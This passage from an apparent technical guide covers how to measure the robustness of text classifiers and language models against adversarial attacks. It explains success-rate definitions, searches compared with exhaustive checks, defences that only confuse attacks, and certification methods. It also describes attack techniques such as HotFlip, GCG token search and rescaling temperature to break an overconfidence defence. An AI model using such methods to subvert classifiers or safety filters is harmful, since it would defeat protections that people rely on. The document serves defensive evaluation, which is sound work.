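| Success rate on texts the classifier got right | 720 / 900 | 80% |
| Share of all texts flipped | 720 / 1,000 | 72% |
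| Share of all texts wrong after the attack | 820 / 1,000 | 82% |
| After-attack accuracy | 180 / 1,000 | 18% |
| Success rate, accepted flips only | 504 / 900 | 56% |
| After-attack accuracy, accepted flips only | 396 / 1,000 | 39.6% |

One experiment can thus be reported as 56%, 72%, 80% or 82%. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (Wang and Wang, 2020) uses the definition in the first row. Dyrmishi and colleagues (2022) instead report the share of adversarial examples that the model still classifies correctly. If the attack produces one final text for each of the 900, that share is 180 / 900, or 20%.

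The success rate alone can also make a poor classifier look robust. If a second classifier gets only 600 of the texts right and the attack flips 420, the success rate is 70%. That is lower than the 80% for the first classifier, but both classifiers are left with 180 correct answers.

The 39.6% figure is still an upper bound, because a longer search might have found valid flips for some of the 216 texts whose flips the judges rejected.

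For a success rate p measured on n texts, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At a success rate of 80%, the margin is 2.6 percentage points with 900 texts and 7.8 with 100. If an attack fails on all 300 texts in a sample, its true success rate could still be about 1%. These margins account only for the random choice of texts, not for variation between training runs or between random starts of the search.

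### Testing the attack on known weaknesses

Testers can measure how much a search misses by comparing its results with an exhaustive check. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) compared HotFlip with such a check on small classifiers of SST film reviews. They allowed up to three typos per sentence, each replacing a letter with one particular neighbour on the keyboard, and ran the classifiers on every version of every sentence. "You've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, which gives 26 versions with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three. The sentence with the most versions had about 1.4 million.

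| Training | Accuracy on clean text | Accuracy under HotFlip | Accuracy over all versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| With random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| With HotFlip examples | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| With interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Two thirds of the sentences that seemed safe under HotFlip had a harmful version, so the attack results were wrong to suggest that training on HotFlip examples had almost solved the problem. For example, HotFlip missed "sern" for "seen" in the sentence above, although this one typo turned a negative prediction positive. For synonym swaps, where no sentence had more than 5,136 versions, the gap between accuracy under attack and accuracy over all versions was much smaller, at 76.8% and 74.6% for the HotFlip-trained classifier.

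*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), by Carlini and colleagues, applies the same idea to language models. GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but some preceding text can change that. For instance, an opening bracket before the name makes a closing bracket likely after it. The researchers tried up to a million token sequences before each prompt and recorded the rarest continuations. An attack then had to find any sequence that produced the same rare continuation, so every test had at least one solution.

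ARCA, a gradient-based search, solved 11.1% of these tests, and GBDA solved 3.1%. When allowed ten times as many tokens, ARCA solved 30.6% and GBDA solved 9.5%. Both searches are older than GCG, so these figures don't describe current optimisers, though the *Claudini* tests showed a similar gap for newer ones in 2026.

An attack's failure is stronger evidence of robustness when the attack finds a larger share of known solutions. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a text has a harmful version. A failed attack lowers that chance only to 47% if the attack finds 11% of the harmful versions that exist, but to 9% if it finds 90% of them.

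Anyone testing a classifier can build a set of known cases by checking every version of a short text with one or two words changed. A 20-word sentence with ten substitutes per word has 19,200 such versions, few enough to check on a small model. An attack's score on this set is likely to overstate how well it finds weaknesses in general, because weaknesses that need only two changes are probably easier to find than those that need ten.

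### Defences that only confuse the search

A defence can make a search fail without removing any adversarial examples. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* by changing only how confident a classifier appears. A classifier computes a score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing all the scores by a number below 1, called the temperature, widens the gaps between them. The same class still has the highest score, so the classifier's answers don't change, but the probabilities move very close to 0 or 1.

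Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's logit leads by 4, which gives it a probability of 98.2%. Deleting an important word cuts the lead to 3 and the probability to 95.3%, so TextFooler ranks that word highly. At a temperature of 0.1, the leads become 40 and 30, and both probabilities round to exactly 1 in standard 32-bit arithmetic, so the word appears to have no influence. The gradient of the loss shrinks towards zero for the same reason and becomes too small to guide gradient-based attacks.

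An attacker can undo this by choosing a new temperature that makes the probabilities realistic on ordinary labelled texts. The attacker searches with the rescaled probabilities, then tests the altered texts on the original classifier. The table gives the accuracy of DeBERTa, a variant of BERT, on MR film reviews.

| Attack | Ordinary classifier | Overconfident classifier | Overconfident classifier, attacker rescales |
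|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| PWWS | 20.4% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 65.6% | 21.6% |

Developers can create the same illusion by accident. One adversarial training method, DDi-AT, includes a step that happens to make the classifier overconfident. Rescaling cut the classifier's accuracy under TextFooler from 56.5% to 18.4%. Raina and colleagues also found that training at a high temperature produced a smaller but real gain. Even after rescaling, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8%, though it lowered accuracy on clean text by one point. Rescaling requires the raw scores, so it suits developers better than outsiders.

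Randomness can also disrupt a search. Wang and Wang's defence swaps random words for synonyms each time the classifier runs. It raised an LSTM's accuracy on IMDB under PWWS from 26.3% to 82.2%. Some of that gain may be real robustness, but PWWS compares probabilities from single runs, which can differ for the same text under this defence. Averaging several runs per candidate would give the attack a steadier signal, but Wang and Wang tested only standard attacks.

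A small attack budget is the simplest reason a model can look more robust than it is, as when Liu and colleagues limited TextFooler to 100 queries on long IMDB reviews. A tester should therefore repeat the attack with larger budgets and see whether the success rate is still rising. A success rate that levels off is reassuring but not conclusive. In the word-level tests by Huang and colleagues, accuracy under HotFlip levelled off as the attack was allowed more substitutions, while the exhaustive check kept finding new errors.

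### Why a retrained model needs a fresh attack

Running old adversarial examples on a new model is quick, but it mostly tests whether the new model shares the old model's weaknesses. In *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) report figures for both kinds of test. They made PWWS examples from AG News, added them to the training data, and retrained four classifiers.

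| Classifier | Ordinary version under attack | Retrained, old examples | Retrained, fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN (convolutional network) | 37.5% | 86.5% | 52.0% |
| LSTM | 30.0% | 86.0% | 56.0% |
| Two-directional LSTM | 29.0% | 85.5% | 53.5% |
| BERT | 68.0% | 94.5% | 78.0% |

The retrained CNN gained only 14.5 points against a fresh attack, although it seems to have recovered almost completely on the old examples. Each figure comes from 200 news items, so the margin of error is about seven points for figures near 50%, much less than the gap between the two tests. A fixed benchmark of adversarial text can likewise overstate the robustness of a model built after it.

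The fresh attack must also suit the defence. Wang and colleagues' own method, synonym encoding, gives each group of synonyms a single code before the text reaches the classifier. With it, BERT scored 89.3% on IMDB under PWWS, compared with 89.5% with no attack. The encoding removes the differences between synonyms that a synonym attack relies on, and the attacks in this test appear to have taken their synonyms from the same embeddings as the defence. An attacker who knew about the encoding would look for substitutes outside the original word's group.

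Such substitutes will nearly always exist. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) tried merging every word with its neighbours, their neighbours, and so on. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A usable encoding has to cut these chains of neighbours somewhere, and the attacker can then replace a word on one side of a cut with its neighbour on the other.

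### Certificates from interval bounds

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no alteration in the search space changes the model's answer to a given text. Certified accuracy, the share of texts that the model answers correctly and that have a certificate, is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy. After-attack accuracy is an upper bound, so robust accuracy lies between the two.

One way to get a certificate is interval bound propagation. Take the one-word review "good", with the embedding (2, 1), and allow two substitutes, "great" at (3, 2) and "fine" at (1, 1). The first number always lies between 1 and 3, and the second between 1 and 2. Suppose the classifier computes the score 2x − y + 0.5 and calls the review positive if the score is above zero. The lowest score these ranges allow combines the smallest x with the largest y:

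2 × 1 − 2 + 0.5 = 0.5

This is above zero, so no substitution can change the answer. The bound is conservative, because no word lies at (1, 2) and the lowest-scoring real word, "fine", scores 1.5. If the formula ended in −0.5 instead of +0.5, all three words would still score above zero, but the bound would be −0.5 and the certificate would fail. A failed certificate therefore doesn't prove that a harmful substitution exists.

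In a full network, the program uses the ranges in one layer to compute the ranges in the next, until it reaches the output. It doesn't have to list the possible word combinations, which numbered 10³¹ for a typical IMDB review in Jia and colleagues' search space. But the ranges usually become looser with every layer. To keep them tight, Jia and colleagues trained their models on the ordinary loss plus the worst loss that the ranges allow. The table compares this method with ordinary training and with adding randomly altered texts to the training data.

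| Model and training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN, ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, CNN, random substitutions | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IMDB, CNN, interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI, attention model, ordinary | 40.3% | 1.4% |
| SNLI, attention model, random substitutions | 70.8% | 1.4% |
| SNLI, attention model, interval bounds | 73.7% | 72.4% |

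The true robust accuracy on these reviews must lie between 74.2% and 75.0% for the CNN trained with interval bounds, but could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2% for the one trained on random substitutions. On SNLI, the model trained on random substitutions scores almost as well under attack as the one trained with interval bounds, but only the interval-bound model comes with a guarantee. The other model may be nearly as robust, or the genetic search may have missed many of its errors.

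Certifying 1,000 IMDB reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours. However, the method lowered accuracy on clean text from 89% to 81%. It also works poorly on deep networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds become too loose to be useful for BERT.

### Certificates from random noise

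Randomised smoothing works with large models because it needs only their outputs. A program makes many random variants of the text, runs the model on each, and returns the most common answer. *CluCERT* (2025) describes a version that masks random words and fills the gaps with similar ones. Other versions delete words.

Suppose the program deletes each word with a probability of 90%, and the model gives the correct answer for 80% of the variants. If an attacker replaces one word, the change matters only in the 10% of variants that keep that word. If the attacker replaces r words, a variant loses all of them with a probability of 0.9^r. The correct answer's share of the vote is then at least

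0.8 − (1 − 0.9^r)

This is 52.9% for three words and 45.6% for four. As *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, an answer that keeps at least half of the probability remains the dominant one, so the program can certify this text against any three replacements but not four. The program estimates the 80% from random variants, so in practice it uses a cautious lower value, and the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. The certificate also covers only the voting system, not the original model on its own.

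*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) improves the deletion method by deleting a larger share of the words in longer texts, which can usually lose more words without harm. Its certificates cover insertions and deletions as well as replacements. On four text classification tasks, the average number of edits it could certify was more than 50% higher than with two earlier methods, and accuracy on clean text fell by at most two points. Each text needs 1,000 runs of the model for the answer and 4,000 for the certificate.

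Stronger noise allows larger certificates but can corrupt the text too much for accurate classification. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026), a classifier of combined text and images had 100% accuracy without noise. Its accuracy fell to 75.7% when the noise replaced tokens at a rate of 10%, 32.4% at 25% and 3.8% at 50%. When the noise affected only a suffix, accuracy at the 50% rate was 88.8%, but the certificate did not cover changes to the rest of the text.

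Restricting the noise to plausible substitutions also helps, if the program chooses them well. The 2022 study on causal intervention reports certified accuracies of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp. In the same study, gaining some robustness with SAFER, an earlier method whose noise linked many unrelated words, lowered clean accuracy from 96% to 82%. Certified accuracies from different studies are comparable only if they cover the same substitutions.

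A larger robustness certificate isn't always better. A guarantee that a model's answer won't change under any three word replacements also covers replacing "good" with "bad", after which the original answer may be wrong. Counting edits is only a rough substitute for checking meaning, as the *AdaptDel* paper acknowledges.

### Whether unrealistic examples protect against realistic ones

Misspelled text is easy to generate, so developers would save effort if training on it also protected a model against well-spelled attacks. The 2022 study by Dyrmishi and colleagues found that it helps a little. They trained one DistilBERT model on examples from DeepWordBug, which changes characters, and another on examples from TextFooler. They then attacked both with PWWS, which they had not used in training. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that each model classified correctly.

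| Dataset | Ordinary training | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR film reviews | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| AG News | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

Using four times as many DeepWordBug examples didn't close the gap. DeepWordBug's examples clustered in a few areas inside the model, while TextFooler's were more spread out, so the character edits probably missed many of its weak points. The type of edit may also explain the advantage here, as in the tests against TextFooler, because PWWS and TextFooler both replace words.

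Raina and colleagues saw the same pattern with DeBERTa. Training on DeepWordBug raised accuracy under DeepWordBug from 20.1% to 37.4%, but it raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 17.8% to 22.4%.

How well unrealistic examples protect a model also depends on the field. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that they protected botnet traffic detectors as well as realistic examples did, and both stopped the test attack completely. For malware detectors, unrealistic examples brought little or no benefit.

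Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, aim for broader protection by training a detector of machine-written text together with its attacker, so that the attacker's examples get harder as the detector improves. A range of attacks and simpler alterations had an average success rate of 5.75% against this detector, lower than against any of the eight defences they compared it with. This suggests some protection against unfamiliar attacks, although a search designed for the finished detector might succeed more often.

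### What each method measures and what to report

The costs in this table are typical figures from the experiments above, and they vary with the length of the text and the settings.

| Method | What the result measures | Access needed | Cost | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-scored edits (HotFlip) | Weakness to a few well-chosen edits | Weights | About 210 passes in each direction for a news item | Treating a misleading gradient as robustness |
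| Gradient-free word search | Weakness to one set of substitutes | Probabilities, or labels for some methods | Tens to thousands of queries per text | Crediting the search for what loose constraints achieved |
| Metropolis-Hastings sampling | Whether a search that favours fluent text can change the answer | Probabilities; weights optional | Up to 6,000 queries per text | Assuming that fluent text has kept its label |
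| Universal triggers | A weakness shared by many inputs | Weights, or many queries | One long search, then no further searching | Counting a trigger that changes the correct answer |
| Token search on language models (GCG) | Whether some string produces a chosen output | Weights | About 256,000 forward passes for 500 steps | Assuming that the result applies to other models |
| Interval bounds | A lower limit on robust accuracy | Weights, and usually special training | About two passes per text | Reading a missing certificate as a weakness |
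| Randomised smoothing | A lower limit for the voting system | Answers only | About 5,000 runs per text | Applying the guarantee to the original model |

A report of an attack or a defence should state:

1. The exact model and version, and its accuracy on the same texts before the attack.
2. The goal, transformation, constraints and search method, with every threshold and setting.
3. The attacker's access, the query limit, and the average number of queries for successes and failures separately.
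4. The number of texts, how the tester chose them, and the denominator of every percentage.
5. Both the success rate and the after-attack accuracy, with margins of error, before and after human review.
6. Results for several budgets and random starts, and for several training runs if the report compares training methods.
7. The share of known adversarial examples that the attack finds.
8. For a defence, the results of a fresh attack designed for it, including checks for overconfidence and randomness.
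9. For a certificate, the alterations it covers, its confidence level, and the certified model's accuracy on clean text.
10. A random sample of the altered texts, printed in full.
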